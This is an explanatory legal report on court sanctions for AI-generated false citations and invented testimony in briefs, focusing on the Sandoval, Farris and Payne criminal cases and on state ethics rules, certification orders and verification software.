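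Candor also clearly affects the penalty, and judges say so, as in *LNU*. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Vaquill also describes a Colorado lawyer who found invented cases before a hearing, did not tell the judge and falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it. The $110,204.38 in *Couvrette* came after the lawyers' side deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that depended on them, which the judge called a coverup.

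But admitting an error does not guarantee a light penalty. The Butler Snow lawyers and all four Mississippi lawyers admitted theirs and were still replaced by other counsel. In June 2026 a New York appeals court ordered a lawyer who had admitted failing to check AI research to pay $8,000, and his firm to pay another $2,500. Loudon (2026) reports that the money went to the state's client protection fund, the same kind of fund that Aarons had to pay into. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers but none on the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The local lawyers in Mississippi also admitted signing without reviewing, but they had to pay $1,000 each and were replaced.

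Harm to other people mostly affects who receives the money a lawyer is ordered to pay. The Florida and New York lawyers had to repay opponents for the work of dealing with false citations. The family in *LNU* won its appeal in November 2025, seven months before the judges punished its lawyers, so harm to clients does not explain those suspensions. In *Flycatcher*, the worst harm to the client came from the penalty itself.

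The judge's view of deterrence may matter as much as any of these factors. Millan and the Butler Snow lawyers filed about the same number of false citations, admitted it and apologized. One difference is that Millan trusted another lawyer's work, while a Butler Snow partner used ChatGPT himself against his firm's policy. That hardly explains why Millan was fined $1,500 and the Butler Snow lawyers were removed and publicly reprimanded. Rule 11, the federal rule applied in *Dehghani*, limits a sanction to what is enough to deter the lawyer and others like him. Judges who disagree about what deters lawyers will therefore choose different penalties for similar conduct.

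Aarons's penalty was toward the severe end for a lawyer who admitted his errors and had no reported earlier warning. The fine was ordinary, but he was also removed from the case and cannot appear in the state's highest court, so his penalty is closer to those of the Mississippi lawyers than to Millan's. The finding that he lacked remorse fits the pattern in the other cases. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* says the usual factors in a penalty are remorse, the number of fabrications, false quotations, repetition after a warning, prompt correction and the effect on the case.

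### What Charlotin's database can show

Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, counted 2,334 cases in Charlotin's database on November 23, 2026. They come from dozens of countries, but most are American, partly because American court records are easier to get. When Vaquill counted in October, 1,492 of 2,184 cases were American, and 885 of those involved people representing themselves. The 587 American cases involving lawyers include warnings and orders to explain as well as penalties. Charlotin had marked only 116 of them as leading to a professional sanction.

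Charlotin also classifies each case by type of error. The table shows how many of 50 decisions from January 9 to 23, 2026, involved each type. Many involved more than one, so the numbers add up to more than 50.

| Type of error | Decisions, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Invented material | 47 |
| Real material misrepresented | 17 |
| False quotations | 10 |
| Outdated law | 2 |

All 47 decisions in the first row involved at least one invented precedent, partly because invented precedents are easy to detect. The mix of errors may also have changed since January. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court that said in February that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law.

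The bigger limitation is that an error enters the database only if someone notices it, a judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. Nobody knows how many AI errors judges and opponents miss. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that most American court decisions come from state trial courts and never reach Westlaw, a major legal research service.

Ninth Circuit judges looked at other briefs by Sethi and found five more citations of nonexistent cases in two pending appeals. Butler Snow hired another firm to examine other filings by the five lawyers who had signed its motions. Twenty-eight lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other false case references. Both searches began with lawyers already in trouble, so neither shows how often lawyers in general cite false cases. A court could estimate that rate by checking a random sample of briefs.

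### Earlier filings with invented facts

Scarcella wrote that Aarons's filing appeared to go further than earlier ones because it contained invented testimony. Charlotin's January entries show that American courts had seen AI errors about the evidence or documents in a case months before the *Sandoval* hearing. Two of the 50 decisions involved what he calls "exhibits or submissions", both in filings by lawyers.

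In *Future Field Solutions v. Van Norstrand*, a federal case in Maryland, he recorded an invented precedent, an invented exhibit or submission, and four misrepresented exhibits or submissions. In *Tolbert v. State*, from Georgia's Court of Appeals, he recorded two false quotations from exhibits or submissions. The Georgia judges referred the lawyer to the state bar and ordered further training. Judging by its name, *Tolbert* appears to be a criminal appeal, which would make it more similar to *Sandoval* than the Maryland case is.

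Neither entry shows that AI invented a witness. An exhibit is an item of evidence, but a submission can be any document one side files, so a false quotation might misquote the opponent's brief rather than testimony. The category could also include an invented witness. If two in 50 were typical, the full database would contain about 90 cases with such errors, but two weeks of decisions are far too few to support that estimate.

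Other evidence is less specific. Calvert cites a May 2026 column that listed "misstated facts" among the AI errors reaching courts. The Volokh Conspiracy mentions a real expert's sworn statement that contained a wrong citation after a lawyer used AI to format it.

Scarcella's cautious wording is therefore accurate if it means that inventing several witnesses in a murder appeal was unusual, and perhaps new. But earlier AI errors were not confined to points of law.

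### Whether penalties deter lawyers

Some judges think small fines have failed. The Indiana judge justified the $15,000 fine by saying that lesser sanctions had been "insufficient to deter" such conduct, and Manasco took a similar view in Alabama. EDRM's *AI Hallucinations, Sanctions, and Context* describes a general move from warnings and fines toward removal and referral for discipline. It also describes a two-year suspension by the Florida Supreme Court in a case that included hallucinated citations.

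Vaquill counted 4 American cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 12. The increase seems to support these judges, but the total could rise even if each lawyer became more careful, because lawyers' use of AI also grew over those years and judges and opponents became more alert to its errors. A fair test would need the number of errors per AI-assisted filing, and nobody counts those filings.

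More recently, the numbers appear to have started falling. Robert gives Charlotin's worldwide counts as 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin does not consider the total especially large, and attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools rather than penalties.

The decline may also be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The quarterly counts add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. But Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 on December 29, 2025. If the counts cover the whole database, he added more than 200 earlier decisions after that date, an increase of about a third. Similar late additions for the summer of 2026 could eliminate much of the drop from 462 to 376.

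Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves could help separate the effect of penalties from that of better models. Both groups benefit when models improve, and judges can fine either or dismiss their cases, but only lawyers can lose a license. If the threat of discipline works, the number of cases with AI errors should fall faster among lawyers. Charlotin's data already separates the two groups, though the comparison would be imperfect because lawyers may also use better tools.

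Penalties might also change which errors lawyers make. Most published cases involve nonexistent precedents, so a lawyer who wants to avoid trouble may check only that every case exists. In *LNU*, the judges cited a 2024 test in which two AI legal research products hallucinated on 17% and 33% of questions, counting answers that misdescribed real sources. They warned that misdescriptions may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to notice. Checking only that cases exist would not have fixed Aarons's brief either.

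The chance of getting caught probably matters more than the size of the fine. If a lawyer has a one-in-ten chance of being caught and paying the median $3,000 fine, skipping the checks costs $300 on average, less than an hour's work at $400 an hour. Doubling the fine would raise that to only $600. Cleaning up afterward can cost much more, since reviewing Butler Snow's filings at ten minutes a citation would have taken 400 hours.

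The threat of punishment does not deter lawyers who do not see the risk. Aarons and the Florida lawyer both said they had not understood how AI could go wrong. Millan trusted a licensed colleague, and Sethi and Rounds relied on a firm ban on AI that evidently failed. Small practices may be especially exposed because fewer people read a brief before it is filed. Stanford CIS, an internet law center, found that solo lawyers and small firms accounted for the overwhelming majority of a sample of 114 cases. Heavier fines give these lawyers more reason to check their briefs, but do not give them anyone else to review their work.

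## What the errors mean for the person whose appeal it is

Oscar Sandoval is still serving a life sentence, and his conviction stands. The justices fined and replaced his lawyer and struck all the briefs without deciding whether his trial was fair, so his appeal is starting again.

### Sandoval's position after the order

Kim Chavez Cook, the public defender who took over on September 2, 2026, can write a new brief in chief and choose her own arguments. She can't add evidence, because the appeal is still limited to the trial record. Appeals courts also usually consider only objections the trial lawyer raised at the time, except for very serious errors. Scarcella reports that Cook declined to comment on the case.

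An accurate new brief gives Sandoval a much better chance of winning the only appeal that New Mexico's constitution guarantees him. If the justices find a legal mistake that may have affected the verdict, he would normally get a new trial. If they decide that the evidence was too weak for any reasonable jury to convict him, the ban on double jeopardy would stop prosecutors from trying him again.

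Sandoval's main loss is time. His appeal had been open for 17 months when Cook took over, but starting again may delay it by only a few months if the justices hear it in the 2026-2027 term. The court's July list of cases for that term already included it, and the justices still expect to hear it then.

Those months matter most if he wins, because he would have spent them in prison anyway if the conviction stands. If the justices overturn it close to their July 2027 deadline, a new jury would hear witnesses describe events from more than three years earlier, and faded memories could hurt either side. The wait also affects the couple's children, who are family to both the defendant and the victim. Soon after the killing, their 19-year-old son told KVIA that he felt happy, disgusted and sad at once.

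Sandoval also lost his lawyer without any reported say in the decision. Aarons is a private attorney, which suggests that Sandoval or his family hired him, but private lawyers in New Mexico also take appeals under contract with the public defender. Generally, only defendants who pay for a lawyer can choose one. Sandoval could presumably still hire someone else. The loss may matter little, since the public defender's office has lawyers who specialize in appeals.

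### A hearing without the client

Aarons did not tell Sandoval about the order to show cause or give him the court papers, saying his client was hard to reach. Bot Mutiny quotes his account of what he told the family instead: "I just said there was a problem with a brief that I filed." Relatives who heard only that could not have known that the brief contained invented witnesses or that the court might remove Aarons from the appeal.

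Aarons had a duty to inform his client, and Sandoval also had a practical reason to know what had happened. Once the justices ordered Aarons to explain himself, the two men's interests differed, because Aarons had his license and reputation to protect, while Sandoval needed an accurate brief as soon as possible and perhaps a different lawyer to write it. No published account mentions a separate lawyer speaking for Sandoval at the August hearing.

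If Sandoval had known, he could have asked for a new lawyer himself or helped identify the false testimony. The justices gave him a new lawyer and a new brief anyway, so not knowing probably made little difference. It would have mattered more if he had wanted to keep Aarons and correct the existing brief.

### How a defense brief can hurt the defendant

The state had little reason to question the brief's false claim that Danny Stanton had testified to threats from Sandoval. Because the defense made the claim, the justices could easily treat it as undisputed.

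It could then count against Sandoval in two ways. If he argued that the evidence was too weak to convict him, the appeals court would view that evidence in the way most favorable to the verdict and assume that the jury believed Stanton about the threats. A false description of the shooter that pointed away from Sandoval would help him much less, because the court would assume that the jury had rejected it.

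The justices could call a mistake by the trial judge harmless, as in *De La O*, if the other evidence looked strong enough. A threat by the defendant would make that evidence look stronger.

The errors could still hurt Sandoval after the appeal. If he later challenged his conviction in federal court, the judge would have to presume that the state courts' findings of fact were correct unless Sandoval rebutted them with clear and convincing evidence. That presumption can cover facts stated by an appeals court, so if the court repeated a threat that ChatGPT invented, Sandoval might have to disprove it. The transcript should allow him to do so, but he would need to know about the error and find someone to present it.

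False testimony that favors the defendant is risky too. A lawyer might base a mistaken identity argument on the invented description of the shooter's clothes and neglect a better argument. If the justices discovered that the description was false, they might also doubt the true parts of the brief.

### The right to a competent lawyer on appeal

In *Evitts v. Lucey* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a defendant has a right to effective help from a lawyer on a first appeal that the state grants as of right. Keith Lucey had appealed a Kentucky drug conviction. His lawyer filed a brief but left out a required form listing basic information about the case, so the state appeals court dismissed the appeal. Lucey had hired his own lawyer, so the right does not depend on who pays.

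To decide whether a lawyer's help was too poor to satisfy the Constitution, courts use a two-part test from *Strickland v. Washington* (1984). The defendant has to prove both parts:

1. The lawyer's work fell below an objective standard of reasonableness.
2. There is a reasonable probability that the result would have been different without the lawyer's errors.

A defendant whose appeal was poorly argued generally has to show a reasonable probability that he would have won with a competent lawyer. The U.S. Supreme Court defined a reasonable probability as one "sufficient to undermine confidence in the outcome". This can be less than 50%, but the Court gave no number.

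Judges presume that the lawyer acted competently, and they allow a lot of room for tactical choices. They can also reject a claim without deciding whether the lawyer was competent if the defendant has not shown harm. A client whose lawyer did terrible work may therefore not get a new appeal.

### If the justices had relied on the false brief

Sandoval does not have to pass this test now, because the justices struck the brief before ruling on his conviction. He might have had to if nobody had noticed the false testimony, the justices had upheld the conviction, and he had discovered the errors a year later.

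He would probably have had to file a petition for habeas corpus, which asks a court to decide whether his imprisonment is lawful. The US Constitution does not guarantee him a lawyer for that. In New Mexico the petition would start in the trial court, and the state Supreme Court could review the result. The justices might then have to consider whether they would have decided his appeal differently with an accurate brief.

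The first part of the test would be easy to meet. A lawyer may leave out a weak argument for tactical reasons, but there is no sensible tactical reason to cite witnesses who do not exist. Comparing the brief with the transcript would prove the error even if Aarons had never admitted it.

Proving harm would be much harder, because the false testimony does not show that an honest brief would have won. The table uses four hypothetical situations to show how proof of harm could depend on what happened at trial and what the justices relied on.

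| Situation | Could Sandoval prove harm? |
|---|---|
| The trial judge made no serious mistake | Almost certainly not, because an accurate brief would have lost too |
| The judge made a mistake, but the justices called it harmless partly because of the invented threats | Quite possibly, especially if their opinion mentioned the threats |
| The judge made a mistake that ChatGPT's summary left out, so the brief never raised it | Possibly, but someone would have to find the mistake in the transcript |
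| The justices rejected an argument about mistaken identity that used the invented clothing description | Only if real evidence supported the same argument |

Sandoval has his clearest case in the second situation, but it depends on how much the justices wrote. If they called the evidence overwhelming without listing it, he would not know whether the threats had mattered. In the third situation, the invented witnesses would be almost irrelevant. His best argument would be about something missing from the brief, and a lawyer would have to reread the whole trial record to find it.

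Sandoval could try to avoid the second part of the test. In *United States v. Cronic* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed judges to presume harm when a lawyer entirely fails to oppose the prosecution's case. He could argue that a brief with invented facts is no better than no brief. But courts reserve this exception for near-total failures, and Aarons did file a brief that made legal arguments, so a judge would probably apply the ordinary test.

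Requiring proof that a lawyer's serious mistake caused harm is sensible because it keeps courts from rehearing many cases that the defendant was bound to lose. But invented testimony corrupts the account of the facts that a court would use to judge the harm. Giving the defendant a new appeal might take less work than working out what the judges would have done with accurate facts.

### *United States v. Farris*: an appointed lawyer's AI draft

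John C. Farris pleaded guilty in a Kentucky federal court to three methamphetamine charges, two of them for distributing the drug, according to Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'*. The judge found he had played a leading role and raised his offense level by two under the federal sentencing guidelines. A two-level increase typically lengthens the recommended sentence by about a quarter. For example, for someone with little or no criminal record, moving from level 29 to 31 raises the range from 87–108 months to 108–135. Farris appealed the increase.

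The court had appointed Steven N. Howe to represent him under the Criminal Justice Act, which pays lawyers to represent people who can't afford one. The appeal went to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky and three other states. The judges became suspicious before they had read much of the appeal. They explain in *United States v. Farris* (2026) that the file containing the main brief was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is an AI tool from Westlaw, the legal research service.

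The judges then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited for them. One supposedly came from the commentary on the sentencing guidelines, and the other two from real decisions, *Washington* and *Anthony*. Howe's reply brief repeated the last two.

The brief also described both decisions wrongly. It claimed the court had reversed a leadership increase in *Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In *Anthony* the court did cancel an increase, but because of how the trial judge had counted the people involved, an issue unrelated to Farris's appeal. The defendant in *Anthony* had conceded that he was a supervisor. The two decisions therefore gave Farris much less support than his lawyer had claimed.

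On February 23, 2026, the court ordered Howe to explain who had written the briefs, whether he had used AI and how he had checked the citations. He also had to supply a copy of every authority he had cited. Howe responded on time and admitted the errors. A member of his staff had uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, and Howe had then worked on it for six hours. He had used the same process for the reply brief. He said he was unfamiliar with the program and had never faced discipline in 40 years of practice.

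The judges appreciated his candor but called his conduct "inexcusable". They refused to pay him for the appeal and removed him from the case. They sent their opinion to the court's chief judge to consider discipline, and also to the Kentucky Bar Association. A new appointed lawyer would write new briefs, and the clerk would lock the old ones. The judges acknowledged that this would further delay Farris's appeal, and they did not decide whether his sentence was too long.

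The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* dates Howe's main brief to October 21, 2025, so about five and a half months passed before the court told Farris's next lawyer to start again. Someone challenging the length of a sentence may serve some or all of the disputed time before winning. If Farris had two years left to serve and a successful appeal would take off 21 months, he would have to win within three months to get the full reduction. His actual release date may be much further away, in which case the delay matters less.

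### *Payne v. State*: a prosecutor's errors in a judge's order

A Georgia court sentenced Hannah Payne to life plus 13 years for murdering and falsely imprisoning Kenneth Herring and for a firearm offense. She asked the trial court for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, opposed the request with a brief that cited nonexistent cases and misdescribed real ones.

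Leslie also wrote a proposed order for the judge. Judges commonly ask lawyers to draft orders, and can edit them before signing. North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *AI errors in murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor* (2026) reports that the judge adopted much of Leslie's draft, including the false citations. The judge denied Payne's request in September 2025, in an order that relied partly on law that did not exist.

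She appealed to the Georgia Supreme Court, where Leslie filed another brief with bad citations. This is the case in which Chief Justice Nels Peterson confronted the prosecutor at oral argument. Leslie said she did not believe the citations had been in the version of the order she submitted. Nine days later, she acknowledged in a sworn statement that she had used AI to draft the proposed order and her briefs against a new trial, and that nobody had independently checked the citations.

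The justices had asked Leslie about nine citations in the order. She identified 12 more bad ones in her trial court briefs and withdrew nine from her appeal brief. The justices then found another she had missed. They granted a request from Payne's lawyers to see what prosecutors had written to the trial judge about the order, including any apology.

In *Payne v. State* (2026), Justice Land wrote that the filings had "sidetracked" the court from deciding Payne's appeal. On May 5 the justices suspended Leslie from practicing before them for six months and required 12 extra hours of training before she could return. She can still practice in Georgia's other courts during the suspension (The Initial Report, 2026). Her office had already suspended her and filed a complaint with the state bar, according to Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case* (2026).

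The justices also admonished the district attorney's office, though two of them disagreed with that part. Justice LaGrua argued that a district attorney has to be able to trust her staff, and that this district attorney had apologized, punished Leslie and promised new policies. The majority answered that Leslie had filed the documents on the office's behalf.

The justices vacated, or canceled, the order denying Payne a new trial and told the trial court to write a new order without a draft from either side. Payne did not have to show that she would have won if the judge had relied on real cases. But she did not win a new trial. The judge can refuse her request again for valid reasons, and she would then have to appeal again.

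The Initial Report adds that the undecided appeal includes claims of ineffective assistance. Payne is still waiting for a reliable ruling on whether her own lawyers failed her, after a prosecutor's unchecked work undermined the first ruling.

### Who bore the cost

| | *Sandoval* | *Farris* | *Payne* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the errors | Defense lawyer | Appointed defense lawyer | Prosecutor |
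| Cost to the defendant | New lawyer, new briefs, probably some months | New lawyer, new briefs, at least five and a half months | Nearly eight months between the flawed order and its cancellation, then a wait for a new ruling |
| Cost to the lawyer | $5,000, removal, possible discipline | No pay for the appeal, removal, possible discipline | Six-month ban from one court, extra training, discipline at work |
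| Cost to the public | A public defender's time | A second appointed lawyer, partly offset by Howe's unpaid fees | A new ruling and perhaps a second appeal |

All three defendants lost time, and none received any reported compensation. The two defense lawyers lost money, but Aarons's $5,000 went to a fund for other lawyers' clients, and the government kept the fees it didn't pay Howe. If Sandoval's family paid Aarons, they may also have paid for a brief that the court threw out.

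Farris had the least control over who represented him. He couldn't afford a lawyer, so the court chose Howe and then Howe's replacement. Sandoval may have picked Aarons himself, though he had little chance of knowing how Aarons would prepare the brief.

Payne's case seems the least fair, because the prosecution made the mistake. The state kept its conviction while she waited in prison for a proper ruling. The justices could have ordered a new trial to give prosecutors a stronger reason to be careful. But the false citations appeared after the verdict, so they could not have influenced the jury, and a new trial would have forced Herring's family and the witnesses to go through the case again.

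The justices could also have tried to save time by deciding Payne's legal claims themselves. The claims about her lawyers would have been difficult to decide this way, because appeals courts rely on the trial judge to settle disputed facts about what a lawyer did and why. The judge's ruling was supposed to provide those findings, but a prosecutor had written most of it.

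## Rules, training and checks meant to keep AI inventions out of court filings

The State Bar of New Mexico had published advice for lawyers about AI before Aarons took on Sandoval's appeal. Its ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 2024-004 on generative AI, which produces text and other content, on September 24, 2024. The bar reprinted the opinion in its *Bar Bulletin* that November, about four months before the appeal opened. Nothing published shows whether Aarons read it.

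### What the ethics opinions ask of lawyers

The committee said lawyers may use AI if they independently verify its "research, citations, and analysis" and correct its mistakes. It also warned them not to rely entirely on a program to check its own work, because an earlier hallucination can cause errors in its later answers. One of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* had done this when he asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real.

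Following this advice would have stopped the brief, but the opinion is advisory, so lawyers, courts and the Disciplinary Board are free to ignore it.

The committee took a strict view of candor, writing that failing to correct an AI tool's errors is "a knowing misrepresentation of the law". New Mexico's candor rule covers only knowing false statements, which seems to protect a lawyer who believed what he filed. If the Board agreed with the committee, Aarons's trust in ChatGPT would not excuse the brief's wrong accounts of *Lopez* and *Manus*. But the committee did not explain how someone can knowingly misrepresent something he believes, and its phrase refers to law, not testimony.

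The committee left lawyers most of the decision about whether to tell clients they use AI. It said a conversation may be necessary if AI plays a significant role in the finished work, if the client asks, or if the lawyer has to give the program confidential information. The first condition fits *Sandoval*, but even if his lawyer had told him about using ChatGPT, Sandoval would have needed to see the draft to know that anything was wrong.

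The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, is also nonbinding. It is clearer about facts, telling lawyers to review AI output before submitting it to a court and to correct misstatements of both law and fact. It also says lawyers must tell clients about their use of AI if the clients ask, or if its output will influence a significant decision in the case. Under the opinion, lawyers generally need a client's informed consent before giving confidential information to a program that learns from what users enter.

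Opinion 512 also lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. In one of its examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of long contracts does not necessarily have to read every contract if he has already checked the program's summaries of a smaller set and found them accurate. That is reasonable for contracts, but it would be a poor way to test a trial summary. A lawyer might try the program on one day of testimony, find no errors, and then upload all five days. If the program cut off files above a certain length, the short test would not reveal it. The stricter advice about court filings would still apply to the brief, but a lawyer who remembered only the contract example could think the short test was enough.

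### Newer rules, and their focus on precedents

Several states have since written new guidance. The New York State Bar Association's governing body approved the 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* on October 31, 2026. One guideline covers diligence and the verification of AI-assisted work, and another covers AI transcripts and summaries of conversations. Colorado added a passage to its professional rules warning that technology "does not diminish a lawyer's responsibilities", according to Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct*. A New York City Bar committee wants a national AI framework in the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

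Restating a lawyer's duty to check the facts probably would not have helped here. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* says that AI creates no new ethical duties and only puts old ones in a new setting. Aarons's case supports that view, because he told the justices that he had failed to check the facts, not that he had been unsure whether he had to.

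California's proposed rule changes address invented citations more clearly than invented testimony. In 2025 the state's Supreme Court asked the state bar to consider putting its AI guidance into the professional rules, and a second round of public comment on the result closed on August 6, 2026. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a comment on candor requiring lawyers to make sure that no cited authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". That covers *Lopez* and *Manus* but not the four invented witnesses, because testimony is not legal authority. A separate comment on competence would require professional judgment about everything that goes into and comes out of an AI tool, which is broad enough to include a trial summary but much less specific. Adding "and testimony"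 to the candor comment would make it cover invented witnesses too.

### Disclosure and certification

Some New Mexico judges require more than a signature on court filings. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Standing Order Establishing Disclosure and Certification Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* applies to all cases before Judge Margaret Strickland. Anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for her must disclose this in the document, name the tool and certify that they have checked the work's accuracy.

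John Sugg, a state trial judge in Carrizozo, imposed a similar order in 2026. He complained that he sometimes could not find anything a motion cited and that searching wasted scarce time. Government Technology's *AI Errors Enter New Mexico State, Federal Case Filings* reports that his order covers lawyers and people representing themselves who use AI to "draft, edit or modify" a filing. They must disclose the use of AI at the top of the document and certify that the AI's language was checked by traditional methods, such as legal databases, "or by a human being".

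Neither order applied to the state Supreme Court, but a similar one might have helped. A note at the top of the brief saying that ChatGPT had helped write it would have given the state's lawyers and the justices a reason to check the facts early, though only after the filing. A lawyer who writes a brief himself from an AI summary might also honestly think that Sugg's order does not apply to him, because the AI drafted only his notes. Strickland's wording makes that mistake less likely because it covers any use in preparing a document.

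The usual objection to certificates is that lawyers already certify their filings by signing them. In *Carter v. UZGlobal LLC* (2025), a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico found that a brief cited at least four cases that appeared not to exist. He could demand an explanation without a special AI rule because a lawyer's signature certifies under Rule 11 that the legal arguments have a basis in law. The same rule covers factual claims, and a lawyer who violates it could also sign a false certificate.

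Certificates may also lose their effect. Ordinary research and word-processing programs now include AI, so if lawyers disclosed every use, nearly every filing would carry the same notice and judges would stop reading it. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South, proposed an AI certificate in 2023 and dropped the idea the next year after lawyers objected.

New Mexico Courts' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Courts*, an undated sheet of interim guidelines, reminds lawyers of the state's rule on signing civil filings. Under that rule, a signature means that the lawyer has read the document and believes there is good ground to support it. A lawyer who trusts a false summary can sign sincerely. If he also had to certify that he had compared every statement about testimony with the trial record, he might realize that signing without having done so would mislead the court.

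A requirement to certify specific checks would have left Aarons to do the checking, omit the certificate or lie. A lie would have made discipline simpler, because it would have been a knowing false statement. The certificate would have to mention the trial record, since the legal databases in Sugg's order do not contain the testimony from Las Cruces. It would not have to mention AI, because a certificate about checking applies equally to a paralegal's summary and would still be meaningful when everyone uses AI.

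Requiring lawyers to attach what they cite would be stronger still. After the false citations in *Carter*, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico ordered the plaintiffs' lawyers to supply a copy of every source they had cited. A court could ask for this from the start, along with the transcript page for each piece of testimony in a brief. Aarons could not have supplied such a page for Officer Sanchez. Federal appeals courts already require an appendix with the important parts of the record.

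The copies have to come from the official record. When the judge in *Mata* ordered the lawyers to produce the cases they had cited, they filed text that ChatGPT had also invented.

The Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) announced a draft opinion on whether the duties of competence and diligence require a lawyer to find misstatements in an opponent's filing and report them to the court. The draft concerns misstatements of fact as well as law, so it could cover invented testimony. In *Sandoval*, such a requirement would have applied only after the false brief was before the justices.

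### The New Mexico committee

When judges issue different orders on AI, lawyers can have trouble knowing which one applies. The New Mexico Supreme Court created its Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts in August 2025. The committee, which includes academics and state lawmakers, is supposed to make recommendations each year. Jane Levy, a family court judge on the committee, wants every lawyer to know each judge's rules.

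On August 25, 2026, four days after Aarons's hearing, Levy and another member, Judge Jarod Hofacket, described its work to state legislators. KANW's *New Mexico judges working on statewide guidelines for artificial intelligence use* (2026) reports that they were writing separate guidelines for lawyers, court staff and people representing themselves. The judges summed up the theme as "Please, don't be dumb." Levy compared AI to spellcheck, a tool like any other. The comparison understates the danger, because AI can add an invented police officer to a brief, a more serious error than the wrong word a spellchecker might introduce.

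No published account describes finished versions of the three sets. In an interim sheet, New Mexico Courts tells lawyers to double-check all AI-generated "text, citations, or summaries" and to disclose AI use to clients if it affects legal advice or the handling of the case. Because it covers summaries, this is the most directly relevant advice in the state, and a lawyer who followed it would not have filed the *Sandoval* brief. The sheet doesn't name its author. It is also undated, so it is unclear whether Aarons could have seen it before he filed.

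The sheet also recommends documenting how AI fits into one's work, which would not have prevented the errors but would have made them easier to trace. Citation errors can easily get through without a chatbot, too. The sheet itself gives the candor rule as Rule 16-302, when the correct number is 16-303.

### Whether training changes behavior

Aarons himself proposed compulsory courses on AI. New Mexico lawyers already have to complete continuing education every year, so the state could reserve an hour or two of it for the subject. NetForLawyers reports that the justices were not persuaded and made individual lawyers responsible for their own competence.

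Courses were available before Aarons took the appeal. The State Bar of New Mexico issue that reprinted the ethics opinion also listed three hour-long courses for December 2024: one on AI and professional conduct at the University of New Mexico's law school, and two webinars on using ChatGPT in legal work. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico has also offered lawyers an AI course. It is unclear whether the courses he mentioned came before the brief.

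There appears to be no study of whether AI courses reduce false statements in lawyers' filings. Evidence from other professions is discouraging. The doctors who accepted planted errors from ChatGPT had completed 20 hours of AI training. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, some consultants got a short introduction to writing good prompts. About 60% of them solved the problem designed to mislead GPT-4, compared with about 70% of those who used GPT-4 without the introduction. The training may have made people more confident in GPT-4 without making them better at noticing its mistakes. A course that teaches lawyers to get more out of ChatGPT could do the same.

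Florida has required lawyers to take technology courses since 2017, but a Florida lawyer still filed at least 46 hallucinations. This is weak evidence about whether courses on AI work, because it involves only one lawyer in a very large state and the required hours can cover other subjects, such as data security.

Warnings, like courses, have not solved the problem. In May 2025 New Mexico's chief federal judge issued a bulletin, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United States District Court* (Gonzales, 2025), warning all lawyers and unrepresented parties in his court that citing nonexistent cases could lead to sanctions. Ropes & Gray list three more rulings on false citations from the same court between September and November of that year, two of them about people representing themselves, though some of the filings may have predated the bulletin. A personal warning failed more clearly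 in *Morgan v. Community Against Violence*. In October 2023 a judge told a woman without a lawyer that citing more fake cases could end her lawsuit. She cited more, and he dismissed the suit.

A more promising course would give lawyers a real transcript and an AI summary containing an invented witness, and have them find the witness. That would teach them more about the risk of AI summaries than another story about fake precedents. To test whether the course works, the bar could randomly assign half of the state's lawyers to take it this year and the rest next year, then check a sample of record citations from briefs each group filed before the second group took it.

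### How software can check a brief against the trial record

Most checking software deals with precedents. It finds each citation in a brief, looks up the volume and page number in a database of decisions, and compares the name, court and year with the entry there. One of the nonexistent cases in *Carter*, *Huddleson v. United States*, was cited with the volume and page number of a real decision, *United States v. Cox*. A program that checked only whether there was a case at that location would have passed it.

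Software of this kind would have passed *Lopez* and *Manus*, which are real decisions, and would not have looked at the testimony at all. Checking testimony takes a different program, which typically works like this:

1. It splits the brief into single claims. "Mariah Chavez testified that the shooter wore a white shirt" contains at least two, that Chavez testified and that she described the shirt.
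2. It divides the transcript into passages and labels each one with its page and speaker, filling in the witness's name where the transcript has only "A."
3. It opens the page that the brief cites, then searches the rest of the transcript for passages with the same names or a similar meaning, so that "a light top" can match "a white shirt".
4. A language model, or a smaller program trained for the purpose, compares each claim with those passages and marks it as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
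5. The lawyer sees the claim beside the passages and decides whether the program is right.

The third step would find no testimony from Officer Amarillo. Chavez is harder to check because the program has to determine that a description of the shooter is missing, which takes a judgment about meaning that checking whether a precedent exists does not.

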